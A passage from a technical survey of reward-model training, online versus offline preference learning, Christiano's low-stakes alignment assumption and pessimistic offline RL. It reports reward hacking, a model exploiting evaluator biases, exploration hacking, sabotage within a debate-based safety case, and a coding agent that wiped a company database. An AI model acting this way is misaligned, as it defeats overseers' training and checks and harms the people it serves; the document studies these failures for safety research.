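The bound limits average regret over all rounds, so it also holds for the best policy in the sequence, but not necessarily for the last. If regret is zero in the first 99 rounds and 0.8 in the hundredth, the average is 0.008, but the last policy is the worst one. Finding the best policy takes further measurements of true reward. Developers can avoid this search by picking a policy from the sequence at random each time they run the system, which achieves the average regret in expectation. Either way, they have to accept whatever the bad policies did before retraining.

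Ross and Bagnell prove a guarantee for the last policy when successive policies come to behave similarly. In the one-step case with rewards between 0 and 1, if the policies' response distributions all end up within a total absolute difference $\epsilon$ of some fixed distribution, the last policy is eventually worse than the average by at most about $\epsilon$. Ross and Bagnell don't guarantee that the policies will settle in this way, but in practice the last policy often did as well as the best one.

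Language models trained this way don't always settle on a stable policy. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report that earlier online algorithms "tank" after some number of batches. Developers can go back to a policy saved before the collapse, which amounts to using the best policy of the sequence, or delay the collapse by lowering the learning rate. Both options gave worse results than the paper's fix, which adds a small positive constant to the training signal of every response.

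Asghari and colleagues also provide the clearest measurement of how many labels such methods can save. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on choices from a simulated labeller, a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their algorithm updated the learned reward model and the policy after every 64 choices. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched the result of collecting 200,000 from the starting policy and training once. Part of this tenfold saving comes not from fresh labels but from how the algorithm selects responses to compare, which uses an estimate of its own uncertainty. The paper's larger figure, a thousandfold saving at a million labels, is an extrapolation.

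*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that reward hacking tends to decrease over successive rounds of retraining as the reward model gets closer to the true preferences, but that the gains also shrink. Restarting each round from the original policy was reliable but limited how far optimisation could go. Policies that started from other points often failed to recover from early reward hacking, even though the reward model had improved.

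### How coverage improves from round to round

In the no-regret argument, coverage is fixed by $\nu$. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, study how coverage changes when the data come from the policy being trained. Their algorithm is an online version of DPO, which fits a policy directly to comparisons. In each round it samples pairs of responses from the current policy, with no exploration distribution, has them labelled, and fits the next policy to those labels alone.

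They assume that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and that policies have the form

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta^\top\phi(x,y)},$$

with known features $\phi$. The target is the best policy under the KL penalty, and some parameter vector $\theta^*$ of length at most $R$ has to produce it exactly. The features must also vary in every direction under the target policy.

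Let $C_*(r)$ be the worst feature coverage of the target by any policy whose parameters lie within distance $r$ of $\theta^*$. It is at most $e^{2r}$. If the current policy is within $r_k$ of the target and the batch contains $n$ comparisons, then with high probability the next policy is within $r_{k+1}$, where

$$r_{k+1}^2\;\propto\;\frac{C_*(r_k)}{n}.$$

A smaller distance means better coverage, so the learner learns more from a batch of the same size in the next round. If $R=5$ and each round halves the distance, the upper limit on $C_*$ falls from about 22,000 to 148 and then to 12.

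Once the batch size exceeds a threshold proportional to $C_*(R)$, the error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds until it reaches a floor. The squared error at the floor is of the order of $R^2/n$, with no coverage factor. For learners that use only comparisons from the starting policy, Kim and colleagues prove a lower bound in which the squared error falls no faster than $C_*(R)/n$. To reach an error of $\epsilon$, the two approaches need roughly

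$$\frac{C_*(R)}{\epsilon^2}\quad\text{and}\quad\max\Big\{\frac{R^2}{\epsilon^2},\;C_*(R)\ln\frac R\epsilon\Big\}$$

comparisons respectively. With $C_*(R)$ at one million, $R=10$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, and ignoring constants, that is 100 million comparisons from the starting policy, or about 5 million collected on-policy. The lower bound is a worst case, which Kim and colleagues obtain by choosing an unfavourable starting policy.

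Unlike the no-regret argument, this guarantee applies to the last policy, because it assumes that the class contains the target, whereas Ross and Bagnell allow every model in the class to be wrong. The constants are very large. The threshold contains a factor of $e^{4\beta R}$, where $\beta$ is the penalty coefficient and $\beta R$ limits the size of the true rewards. With $\beta R=1$, ten features and an error that halves each round, the theorem's explicit constants require a batch more than a million times as large as $C_*(R)$. Developers can therefore use the theorem to understand why on-policy data can help, but not to decide how many labels to buy.

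Kim and colleagues' second algorithm again uses a half-and-half mixture, drawing half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution designed to be informative about every direction in feature space. It needs only two rounds, and the number of comparisons is proportional to $dR^2/\epsilon^2$ for $d$ features, regardless of how well the starting policy covers the target. However, developers need to know the features and solve an optimisation problem for every prompt to construct the fixed distribution.

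In their experiments, a reward model replaced human labellers. On a summarisation task with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, online DPO improved over five rounds, while DPO on the first round's data levelled off early and got worse after the first pass. On general chat with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark was 32.0% before training. Three passes over fixed data raised it to 41.3%. With online DPO, it was 39.8% after the first round, 43.2% after the second and 45.4% after the third.

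In the summarisation test, the baseline reused its first batch of labels while online DPO received new ones in every round, and so ended with five times as many. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of on-policy labels from the benefit of more labels. Asghari and colleagues hold the number of labels fixed in their comparison, but they change other parts of the algorithm.

### When the starting policy almost never gives a good response

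Labelling the policy's own responses doesn't help if none of them is good. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove this for online DPO with just two possible responses. For any penalty coefficient $\beta$ below about 0.087, there is a reference policy such that, with constant probability, every policy in the first

$$\tfrac12\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds has a regret of at least 1/8, measured after the KL penalty. That is only six rounds at $\beta=0.05$ but about 134,000 at $\beta=0.01$. The reference policy gives the better response so rarely that the algorithm may never sample it, and comparisons between two copies of the worse response contain no information. Xie and colleagues stress that the failure occurs in spite of on-policy sampling.

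Their remedy changes the DPO objective to favour policies that move probability away from the reference policy's usual responses, and pairs each response from the current policy with one from the reference policy. Under suitable conditions, the number of labels needed no longer depends on how well the reference policy covers good responses.

That removes the need for extra labels but not for extra computation, because an algorithm has to generate responses before it can choose which ones to label. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study algorithms that can only access a language model's responses by sampling them. In the worst case, the number of samples these algorithms need grows with the largest density ratio between the best penalised policy and the reference policy. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.05$,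 this ratio can be as high as $e^{20}$, or about 485 million.

Kim and colleagues cite both results as showing that any learner, online or offline, needs this many samples. Online DPO and similar methods do need this many labels, but algorithms that explore deliberately do not. Kim and colleagues' convergence theorem is consistent with the lower bounds, because its batch-size threshold includes the starting policy's coverage.

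### Reweighting old labels

Some developers can't afford new labels in every round. Without them, the reward model goes stale after the first policy update, for the reasons given earlier. The reweighting that Ackermann and colleagues propose as a remedy gives each old comparison the weight

$$w(x,y_w,y_l)=\frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_1$ is the starting policy and $\pi_i$ the current one. With these weights, the average loss on the old data equals the average loss on comparisons from $\pi_i$. Refitting the reward model with unlimited data would therefore produce the same model as unlimited new labels on $\pi_i$'s responses.

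Coverage matters again when data is limited. The error bound of Ackermann and colleagues is proportional to the largest weight $W$, and the part due to random sampling is proportional to $W/\sqrt n$ for $n$ comparisons. If $\pi_i$ makes every token of two 53-token summaries 1.1 times as likely as before, the weight of that pair is about 24,000. Keeping the sampling part of the bound as small as it is with a weight of 1 would take roughly 600 million times as many comparisons.

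In practice they retrain the reward model only once or twice, after every 100,000 training samples, and raise the weights to the power of 0.001. This turns a weight of one million into 1.014, so the weights become nearly uniform. They also change the KL penalty at each stage to measure distance from the previous stage's policy instead of the starting policy.

The complete method achieved higher win rates than standard reinforcement learning. The win rate is how often a response scored higher than the dataset's reference response according to a large reward model, which served as the true reward. On summarisation, the method raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model from 62.9% to 73.6%, and that of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from 64.9% to 79.8%. The gains on a chatbot task were about three percentage points. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, the win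 rate on summarisation rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

Whether the weights produced these gains is less clear. In a test with a single random seed, standard training had a win rate of 59.6%. Changing the reference point of the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model raised it to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Most of the improvement therefore came without any correction to the reward model, and the gap between 67.5% and 68.6% is smaller than the variation between seeds in the main experiment. Across powers from 0.001 to 0.03, the win rate ranged from 70.0% to 74.4% with no clear trend.

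Moving the reference point has a cost of its own. Kim and colleagues show that if the reward stays the same and each of $K$ rounds is solved exactly, the final policy is

$$\pi_K(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{K\hat r(x,y)/\beta},$$

the same as after one round with the penalty coefficient divided by $K$. As $K$ grows, the policy collapses onto the responses with the highest learned reward. Ackermann and colleagues did test standard training with weaker penalties, and none matched their full method, so a weaker penalty isn't the whole explanation either.

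### Does coverage explain the benefit of online training?

Theories about fresh labels can't explain why online training often works better than offline training even when nobody collects new labels. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) study this case in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. In their "online" experiments, the policy generates new responses and a reward model fitted to the original comparisons ranks them. Sampling from the policy can't create new information about human preferences. They prove that online and offline training give the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards and both methods optimise exactly.

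In practice, however, online training outperformed offline training by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points across a range of dataset sizes when Swamy and colleagues compared them on a summarisation task. Both methods used DPO, with the same starting model and human data. For the online version, they sampled 25 responses per prompt and trained on the best and worst according to the reward model. Online training also improved a policy that had already been trained with offline DPO.

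Song and colleagues, whose counterexample for DPO appeared above, attribute the advantage of online methods to coverage, since sampling lets these methods enforce the KL penalty. Swamy and colleagues think this explains only part of the advantage. The gap remained even though their two versions used the same form of regularisation, and some methods with no explicit penalty for leaving the reference policy also perform well.

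They propose instead that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can then learn a simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning only has to search among policies that are optimal for simple rules, whereas offline training searches among all policies. If so, the advantage of online training should vanish when judging is as hard as writing, and two tests were consistent with this. With two-word summaries, online training added at most about one percentage point. It added nothing when the reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a human-written reference summary, which a judge can compute only by knowing that summary.

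Neither test rules out coverage as the explanation. Two-word summaries are easier to write, but there are also far fewer of them, so a fixed dataset covers them much better. In the ROUGE-L test, a reward model that hadn't learned the reference summaries would label new responses poorly, and online training on those labels wouldn't help under either theory. The strongest evidence for the proposal is the gap that remained when the data, starting model and optimiser were the same.

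These results are compatible with the case for fresh labels. Scoring new responses with an old reward model can help the policy make better use of the information already in that model, but correcting the model requires new labels. If no labeller has ever judged action $c$, relabelling with the old model repeats any error in its score for $c$, and there are no comparisons involving $c$ to reweight.

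## When average accuracy over time is enough: the low-stakes assumption

Retraining corrects a reward model only after some policy has acted on its mistakes. Developers can usually tolerate a few hundred poor answers from a chatbot before the next update, but nobody would accept as many mistakes from a system that controls a power grid. *Low-stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) assumes a low-stakes situation, in which no small number of decisions matters much, so people care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect data and retrain. Under this assumption, developers still need a good training objective, but they don't have to foresee every situation their system will meet.

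### The largest loss, the delay and the number of decisions

Suppose a system makes $T$ decisions and outputs $y_t$ at step $t$. Call a system *aligned* if it decides as its developers would want. Let $U_t(y)$ be the total expected utility if the system outputs $y$ at step $t$ and every later output is aligned. The largest loss from one decision is a number $\rho$ (no longer the distribution of prompts) such that

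$$U_t(y)-U_t(y')\le\rho\quad\text{for all }t,\,y,\,y'.$$

Because $U_t$ counts everything that follows, $\rho$ includes any lasting damage that perfect behaviour afterwards couldn't repair.

The delay $k$ is also a number of decisions. Developers can train the system on all data up to step $t$ before it has to make decision $t+k$. The product $\rho k$ is then the most harm the system can do before retraining takes effect. Christiano's target is a total utility that falls short of an aligned system's by at most the order of

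$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt T .$$

With $\rho=0.01$, $k=10$ and $T=10{,}000$, and ignoring constants, the target is $0.01\times10\times100=10$. Making every decision as badly as possible would give a total loss of 100. Meeting the target means an average loss of 0.001 per decision, and this average falls as $T$ grows.

With $\rho=1{,}000$, the same formula gives a million. That is still a tenth of the worst case, but the target now allows disasters. In both cases, it allows $k\sqrt T=1{,}000$ decisions to go as badly as possible. At the lower stakes, these mistakes add up to a loss of 10, while at the higher stakes a single one causes a loss of 1,000. Since $\rho$ is a maximum, one dangerous decision among thousands of harmless ones is enough to raise it.

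### Why on-policy labels can be enough

The argument assumes that people can label the decisions that actually arise, that a system that keeps training on those labels adapts when its inputs change, and that the bad decisions it makes while adapting do little harm because the stakes are low. If all three premises hold, distribution shift is only a temporary problem.

To connect total utility to single decisions, write $y_t^*$ for the aligned output at step $t$. $U_t(y_t)$ already assumes that the next output is aligned, so on average it equals $U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*)$. Neighbouring terms therefore cancel, and in expectation

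$$U_1(y_1^*)-U_T(y_T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[U_t(y_t^*)-U_t(y_t)\big].$$

If one bad decision lowers the best attainable total from 100 to 99 and a second lowers it from 99 to 97, the shortfall is $1+2=3$. Each term compares two outputs in the situation the system has actually reached. Unlike asymptotic optimality, this sum includes the full loss from entering a trap.

Online learning theory can bound the sum. Let $\ell_t(w)$ be the expected loss of utility at step $t$ with parameters $w$, and let $g_t$ be its gradient at the current parameters $w_t$. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ sets $w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta g_t$, so for any fixed parameters $w^*$

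$$\lVert w_{t+1}-w^*\rVert^2=\lVert w_t-w^*\rVert^2-2\eta\,g_t\cdot(w_t-w^*)+\eta^2\lVert g_t\rVert^2 .$$

If the loss is convex, its graph lies above all its tangents, which means that $\ell_t(w_t)-\ell_t(w^*)\le g_t\cdot(w_t-w^*)$. Summing over all steps gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\ell_t(w_t)-\ell_t(w^*)\big]\le\frac{D^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta\,G^2\,T}{2},$$

where $D$ is the width of the set of allowed parameters and $G$ the largest length of a gradient. The best step size makes the right-hand side $DG\sqrt T$. Gradients scale with the utility at stake, so this is of the order of $\rho\sqrt T$, which is Christiano's target for $k=1$.

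The comparator $w^*$ never has to be run, because the proof uses only gradients at the current parameters, which developers can estimate from labels on the current policy's own outputs. In the coverage bounds, a density ratio extended accuracy from the data to the comparator. Here convexity replaces the density ratio, because the slope at the current parameters limits how much better any other parameters could be.

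For longer delays, Christiano expects much the same result. This is easy to check with convex losses. Let $k$ learners take turns, so that each makes every $k$-th decision and has its labels in time for the next. Each has regret of order $\rho\sqrt{T/k}$, so their total is of order $\rho\sqrt{kT}$, which is 3.2 in the low-stakes example instead of 10. The difference matters for large systems. If a model makes a million decisions a day and developers retrain it daily, $k$ is a million. The target $\rho k\sqrt T$ then falls below the worst case $\rho T$ only after $k^2$ decisions, or about 2,700 years, while the bound for convex losses falls below it after the first day.

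### What happens without convexity

The loss of a neural network isn't convex, so a near-zero gradient doesn't show that no better policy exists. In the three-action example, a policy that always plays $a$ earns 0.2 less than it could by playing $b$. But if its parameters make the probability of $b$ practically zero, the gradient towards $b$ is practically zero too.

Christiano concedes that no proof covers this case and offers a heuristic argument instead. If gradient descent can't find the best parameters, both aligned and unaligned systems perform worse, so the system should be compared with the best model that training can find. Any satisfactory alignment method must come with an explanation of why an aligned model isn't much harder to find than an unaligned one, which is roughly what the regret bound requires. Christiano considered the experiments known in 2021 consistent with this argument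 and promised to revise it if later results were not.

The later experiments on fresh labels are less reassuring. Some online algorithms collapsed, and some policies never recovered from early reward hacking. Asghari and colleagues found a fix for the collapse, so these results don't refute the premise, but they show that steady adaptation depends on the algorithm.

The aligned comparator also changes over time. Christiano compares the system at each step with an aligned system of similar ability, and ability grows during training. If the comparator's parameters travel a total distance $P$, the same derivation gives

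$$D\,G\,\sqrt T\,\sqrt{1+\frac{2P}{D}} .$$

A comparator that crosses the whole parameter set twelve times makes the bound five times as large. If it keeps moving at a constant speed, $P$ grows in proportion to $T$, and so does the bound, which then no longer implies that the average loss will shrink. Christiano isn't worried about this, partly because matching one fixed comparator, the most capable aligned model at the end of training, would also be enough. The usual bound for convex losses then applies again, though Christiano expects this version to be somewhat harder to achieve.

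### When the labels are wrong

Nobody can compute $U_t$ exactly, because which of two decisions is better may depend on facts that people only learn years later. Christiano therefore settles for a system that does as well as an aligned one in expectation, given what people can know at the time.

Systematic errors in the labels are a bigger problem. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, add a term for them. If the training signal leaves the system making mistakes in a share $\varepsilon'$ of cases, the total loss is of the order of

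$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt T+\rho\,\varepsilon'\,T .$$

With $\rho=0.01$, $k=10$ and $\varepsilon'=1\%$, the first term is 10 after 10,000 decisions and the second is 1. Both are 100 after a million decisions, and from then on the labels' errors contribute more than the first term. The average loss never falls below $\rho\varepsilon'$, however often developers retrain.

Under the low-stakes assumption, the system no longer has to generalise to situations it hasn't met, but the labels still have to be right when those situations arrive. If people label every decision, this depends on their judgement. If a learned reward model does the labelling, it has to generalise instead, and the problems of frozen reward models return. In either case, the labels have to be accurate only on decisions that arise, which is a much weaker requirement than accuracy on every policy.

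Low stakes also don't rule out a very bad outcome. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps over thousands of days. If people can't understand what the AI systems are doing, things can still get steadily worse through decisions that each look harmless. In the formula, $\varepsilon'$ is then close to 1 and the loss approaches $\rho T$, the worst possible total. Retraining doesn't help, because every step gets a good label.

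A later review of Christiano's post argues that existing techniques are good enough to consider the low-stakes problem solved, although the reviewer doesn't expect anything close to a formal proof. That seems premature. In the experiment that *The Policy Cliff* discusses, the model learned to exploit its evaluators' biases under low-stakes conditions. No single answer had to do much harm, and new labels from the same evaluators would have rewarded the same behaviour.

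### Average and worst-case guarantees

A bound on total loss doesn't restrict when the losses occur. In the example, the target allows 1,000 mistakes of the worst kind. A system that has made 50 of them in its first 9,000 decisions could get the next 950 wrong and still meet the target. A good record therefore doesn't guarantee that the next decision will be right, and when the stakes are high, that one decision may matter a great deal.

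Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, express the difference as one between a sum and a product. Standard theory adds up payoffs. If each payoff is instead the probability of getting through a step without a catastrophe, the chance of getting through all of them is the product. Suppose the average loss of 0.001 per decision were a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. The average payoff would be an excellent 0.999, but the chance of surviving 10,000 decisions would be

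$$0.999^{10{,}000}\approx0.000045,$$

or about one in 22,000. For a 99% chance of survival, the risk per decision would have to average about one in a million.

Plaut and colleagues therefore ask for the *total* regret to go to zero, not just the average. They prove that this is impossible in general for an agent that consults a mentor on a shrinking share of steps. In the worst case, such an agent is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor would always avoid one. Total regret can go to zero if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense and advice for one situation carries over to similar ones. With $n$ features describing each situation, the bound on total regret after $T$ decisions is then proportional to $T^{-1/(2n+1)}\log T$. For ten features, this bound grows until about 1.3 billion decisions before it falls, so the theorem shows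 what is possible in principle but would be little use for certifying a real system.

### Irreversible actions and avoided ones

An agent that learns continually from its own experience can generally handle distribution shift well. As soon as it does something unfamiliar, it receives data about the situation, which then becomes familiar. There are two exceptions.

The low-stakes assumption can fail when actions are irreversible, because the agent learns of its mistake too late to correct it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. If the rewards are 1 and 0 per step, an agent that guesses has an expected regret of $T/2$. This meets the low-stakes target,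 but only because the target is vacuous. A single choice is worth $T$, so $\rho=T$ and the target is at least $T^{3/2}$, which is more than the maximum possible regret of $T$.

As Plaut and colleagues point out, most theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any error, for example because someone periodically resets it. The low-stakes assumption is slightly different. It allows permanent mistakes that do little harm, and serious damage that an aligned system could easily repair afterwards.

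The other exception is deliberate avoidance. A person who stays away from an addictive drug for fear of wanting more never gets the experience that would change their mind. A capable AI system might similarly avoid behaviour that training would reinforce. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and describe it as a major gap in their own argument. As with the underrated action in the three-action example, labels on the system's own decisions can't reveal the problem. No single decision has to lose much, but if the system forgoes 0.2 points at every step, its regret grows in proportion to $T$. Christiano's definition assumes that the system sometimes acts at random, which would help against accidental neglect, but a system that controls its own exploration might not act at random.

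Buhl and colleagues suggest ways to test for exploration hacking. Developers could draw many responses from a trusted model and keep the best, which gives a lower bound on what exploration should find. In a debate between two AI systems, they could also hold one debater fixed and train the other against it. If the fixed debater's reward doesn't fall much, this suggests the fixed debater wasn't exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee.

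### A deleted database

Mallett (April 2026) reported in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* that the coding agent Cursor had wiped a company's database in nine seconds. Retraining a model takes longer than that, so the whole loss falls within one retraining delay. Whether the agent needed one command or a thousand does not change $\rho k$, because a few large losses can give the same product as many small ones.

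Whether decisions are low-stakes depends on whose losses count. Suppose an agent saves its users $100 in each of a million sessions but destroys a database worth $1 million in one of them. The average benefit is still about $99 per session. This may count as low-stakes for the agent's developer, who can retrain the agent before the next million sessions, but not for the company that lost its database, which can't average its loss over a million sessions.

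Whether the stakes are low also depends on the system's surroundings. A recent backup out of the agent's reach would reduce the loss to some downtime and a few hours of work. Developers can therefore lower the stakes by changing the situation in which they place a system, but a training method can also raise them. Buhl and colleagues note that a system may become more capable through online training and then need fewer bad actions to do serious harm. The original estimate of $\rho$ and any guarantee based on it would then no longer hold.

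In their safety case, Buhl and colleagues describe a deployment designed to keep the stakes low. An AI agent does research inside an offline data centre for, say, 12 hours, sends out a report, and is then reset. Each of its actions is judged by debate, and developers retrain it every $k$ steps. Another model checks the finished report in repeated debates, and the developers use the report only if it passes every time. Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error does as much damage as possible, and argue that sabotage would still take more bad actions than the agent can manage in one run.

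With 1,000 actions per run and an error rate of 1%, the agent makes ten bad decisions per run on average. If sabotage takes 50, that average is reassuring only if the errors are spread out across runs. Over 100 runs, the same rate allows 1,000 errors, which could all fall in one run. The argument therefore needs a limit on errors in each run, or some reason to think that the agent can't concentrate them. Resetting the data centre makes coordination harder, though Buhl and colleagues admit that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating. They don't consider the overall argument strong with current techniques.

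They also expect the low-stakes claim to fail for the most dangerous superhuman systems. One idea for those systems is to have them propose many actions and to judge the proposals before carrying any out. Feedback would then arrive before any damage, but the judges would have to predict the consequences of actions that nobody has taken.

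## Pessimism: conservative methods from offline reinforcement learning

When running a flawed policy even once is too dangerous, developers can't wait for new labels to correct it, so the learner has to use existing data. In *offline reinforcement learning*, the learner gets a fixed dataset of situations, actions and rewards from earlier policies and has to choose a policy without collecting more data. Training a language model against a frozen reward model is offline in the same sense, since no new labels arrive.

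Offline methods run no new trials, so they cannot correct an overestimate of a policy's value before the policy is used. They are therefore designed to keep the optimiser from choosing overestimated policies. Many do this by ranking policies by a low estimate of their value, an approach known as pessimism.

### Why a lower estimate is enough

Suppose that $\underline J(\pi)$ is a valid lower estimate, so that $\underline J(\pi)\le J(\pi)$ for every policy in $\Pi$, and that training picks the policy with the highest lower estimate. Then

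$$\begin{aligned}
J(\pi_{\mathrm{comp}})-J(\pi_{\mathrm{run}})&\le J(\pi_{\mathrm{comp}})-\underline J(\pi_{\mathrm{run}})\\
&\le J(\pi_{\mathrm{comp}})-\underline J(\pi_{\mathrm{comp}}).
\end{aligned}$$

The top line holds because the lower estimate is valid for the deployed policy, and the bottom line holds because training selected that policy over the comparator. This removes the overestimation term from the regret decomposition, leaving only the gap between the comparator's true value and its lower estimate.

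Most methods build the lower estimate by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty, $\underline J(\pi)=\hat J(\pi)-\Gamma(\pi)$. If every learned value is within $\Gamma(\pi)$ of the true one, regret against $\pi_{\mathrm{comp}}$ is at most $2\,\Gamma(\pi_{\mathrm{comp}})$. Under the same condition, the deployed policy is worth at least $\underline J(\pi_{\mathrm{run}})$. This second guarantee involves no comparator, and developers know the bound before they deploy the policy.

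The penalty has to differ between policies. Buckman and colleagues point out that subtracting the same large constant from every value gives a valid lower estimate but leaves the choice of policy unchanged.

In the three-action example, suppose the dataset holds 1,000 labels, the model overrates $c$, and the penalty for each action is one over the square root of its number of labels.

| Action | Labels | True reward | Learned reward | Penalty | Lower estimate |
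|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 900 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| $b$ | 99 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| $c$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

Training now picks $b$, the best action, where plain maximisation picked $c$. The bound on regret is 0.2 and the actual regret is zero.

Pessimism does not correct underestimates. If the model scores $b$ at 0.5 instead, the lower estimate for $b$ falls to 0.40, training picks $a$, and the regret is 0.2, the same as without the penalty. Pessimism can also cause this loss when all the scores are right. If $a$ has 900 labels and $b$ has fewer than 19, the lower estimate for $b$ is below that for $a$, so training picks $a$.

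The square-root rule comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If labels lie between 0 and 1 and are right on average, the average of $n$ labels exceeds the true reward by $1/\sqrt n$ or more at most 13.5% of the time. Covering three actions at once with 95% confidence takes a penalty of $1.43/\sqrt n$, and covering a million takes $2.9/\sqrt n$. Having many actions therefore hurts this method much less than having few labels on the good ones.

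### Penalties for uncertainty and penalties for distance

Buckman and colleagues compare three families of algorithms. Let $U(\pi)$ be an amount that, with high probability, the error in the estimated value of $\pi$ does not exceed. Their Theorem 2 covers naive algorithms, which take the estimates at face value:

$$\mathrm{Regret}\le\inf_\pi\big(J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)+U(\pi)\big)+\sup_\pi U(\pi).$$

Theorem 3 covers *uncertainty-aware* algorithms, which subtract $\alpha\,U(\pi)$ from each policy's value, for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

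$$\mathrm{Regret}\le\inf_\pi\big(J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)+(1+\alpha)\,U(\pi)\big)+(1-\alpha)\sup_\pi U(\pi).$$

The parameter $\alpha$ sets the degree of pessimism. When $\alpha = 0$ the algorithm is naive, and when $\alpha = 1$ the supremum vanishes but the uncertainty about a good policy counts twice. The best setting is usually between the two. In the three-action example, training picks $b$ when the penalties in the table are multiplied by anything from 0.23 to 2.97. A smaller multiplier makes it pick $c$, and a larger one makes it pick $a$.

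Uncertainty-aware algorithms need $U(\pi)$, which is easy to calculate from counts but hard to calculate for a neural network. *Proximal* algorithms avoid the problem by penalising a policy's distance from the policy that produced the data. Buckman and colleagues measure this distance by total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities. In each situation the penalty is $\alpha/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the total variation, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If $D(\pi)$ is the discounted total of these distances along the policy's path, with the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ included, Theorem 4 gives

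$$\mathrm{Regret}\le\inf_\pi\big(J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)+U(\pi)+\alpha D(\pi)\big)+\sup_\pi\big(U(\pi)-\alpha D(\pi)\big).$$

At $\alpha=1$ the supremum shrinks to the uncertainty about the data policy's value. The paper says the supremum is then zero or less, which can't be right in general because the data policy is not penalized. However, $D(\pi)$ stays the same no matter how much data is added, so a proximal algorithm may never reach the best policy. Once $\alpha$ reaches $1-\gamma$, the algorithm just imitates the data.

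The three-action example, treated as a single step, shows a further weakness. Total variation penalises moving probability from $a$ to $b$ exactly as much as moving it from $a$ to $c$, because it ignores how rare an action is in the data. Since $c$ has the higher learned reward, the optimiser moves probability to $c$ when $\alpha$ is below 0.4 and copies the data policy when $\alpha$ is above 0.4, so no value of $\alpha$ makes it move probability to $b$.

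Buckman and colleagues show that a proximal penalty is an uncertainty penalty that treats every departure from the data as maximally uncertain. They conclude that better uncertainty estimates for neural networks would make proximal methods obsolete.

Their 2020 experiments were small, using a grid world with 64 cells, four moves and a 20% chance of a random move. In one test, they fixed the dataset at 2,000 transitions and varied the policy that collected it from random to optimal. In another, they increased the dataset from 1 to 200,000 transitions, with half of the actions random. The trends, averaged over 1,000 trials, matched the theory. The uncertainty-aware algorithm did best overall. The proximal algorithm improved on imitation but did not reach the optimum as data accumulated.

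No usable uncertainty estimate was available for the four simplified Atari games, so the experiments there tested only the proximal kind of pessimism. With 500,000 transitions per dataset, proximal pessimism copied near-optimal data well and improved somewhat on exploratory data, apart from the weak result on Freeway described earlier. Each result is an average of only three trials.

They also chose the penalty's strength by manual search. They say that tuning it properly requires running each policy in the environment, which the offline setting forbids.

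### Pessimism over many steps

In problems with many steps, a small overestimate can spread, because the value of an early action depends on the estimated values of later ones. Pessimistic value iteration, the algorithm of Jin and colleagues, subtracts a penalty at every step. Working backwards from the last step, it computes

$$\hat Q_h(s,a)=\hat r_h(s,a)+\hat{\mathbb E}\big[\hat V_{h+1}(s')\mid s,a\big]-\Gamma_h(s,a),$$

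where $\hat V_{h+1}(s')$ is the estimated value of the next situation. In each situation the policy takes the action with the highest $\hat Q_h$. Algorithms that explore often add a bonus for uncertainty, and this one uses the same quantity with the sign flipped.

The penalty must be at least as large as the error in the estimated reward plus next value, for every situation, action and step at once, with probability at least $1-\xi$. Jin and colleagues call a penalty that meets this requirement a $\xi$-uncertainty quantifier. The regret is then at most

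$$2\sum_h\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

The expectation follows the best policy's path, so uncertainty elsewhere doesn't enter the bound.

*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reviews a sharper version in which the penalty also depends on how much outcomes vary. For $n$ recorded episodes, the main term of its bound is, up to constants and logarithms,

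$$\sum_h\sum_{s,a}\frac{d_h^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{\sqrt{d_h^{\mu}(s,a)}}\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{s,a}(r_h+V^*_{h+1})}{n}},$$

where $d_h^{\pi^*}$ and $d_h^{\mu}$ are the probabilities that the best policy and the data policy reach a situation and take an action at step $h$. In the three-action example the first fraction is $1/\sqrt{0.099}\approx3.2$, the coverage coefficient of the policy that always plays $b$. An action with a predictable outcome needs few trials even if the data rarely contain it.

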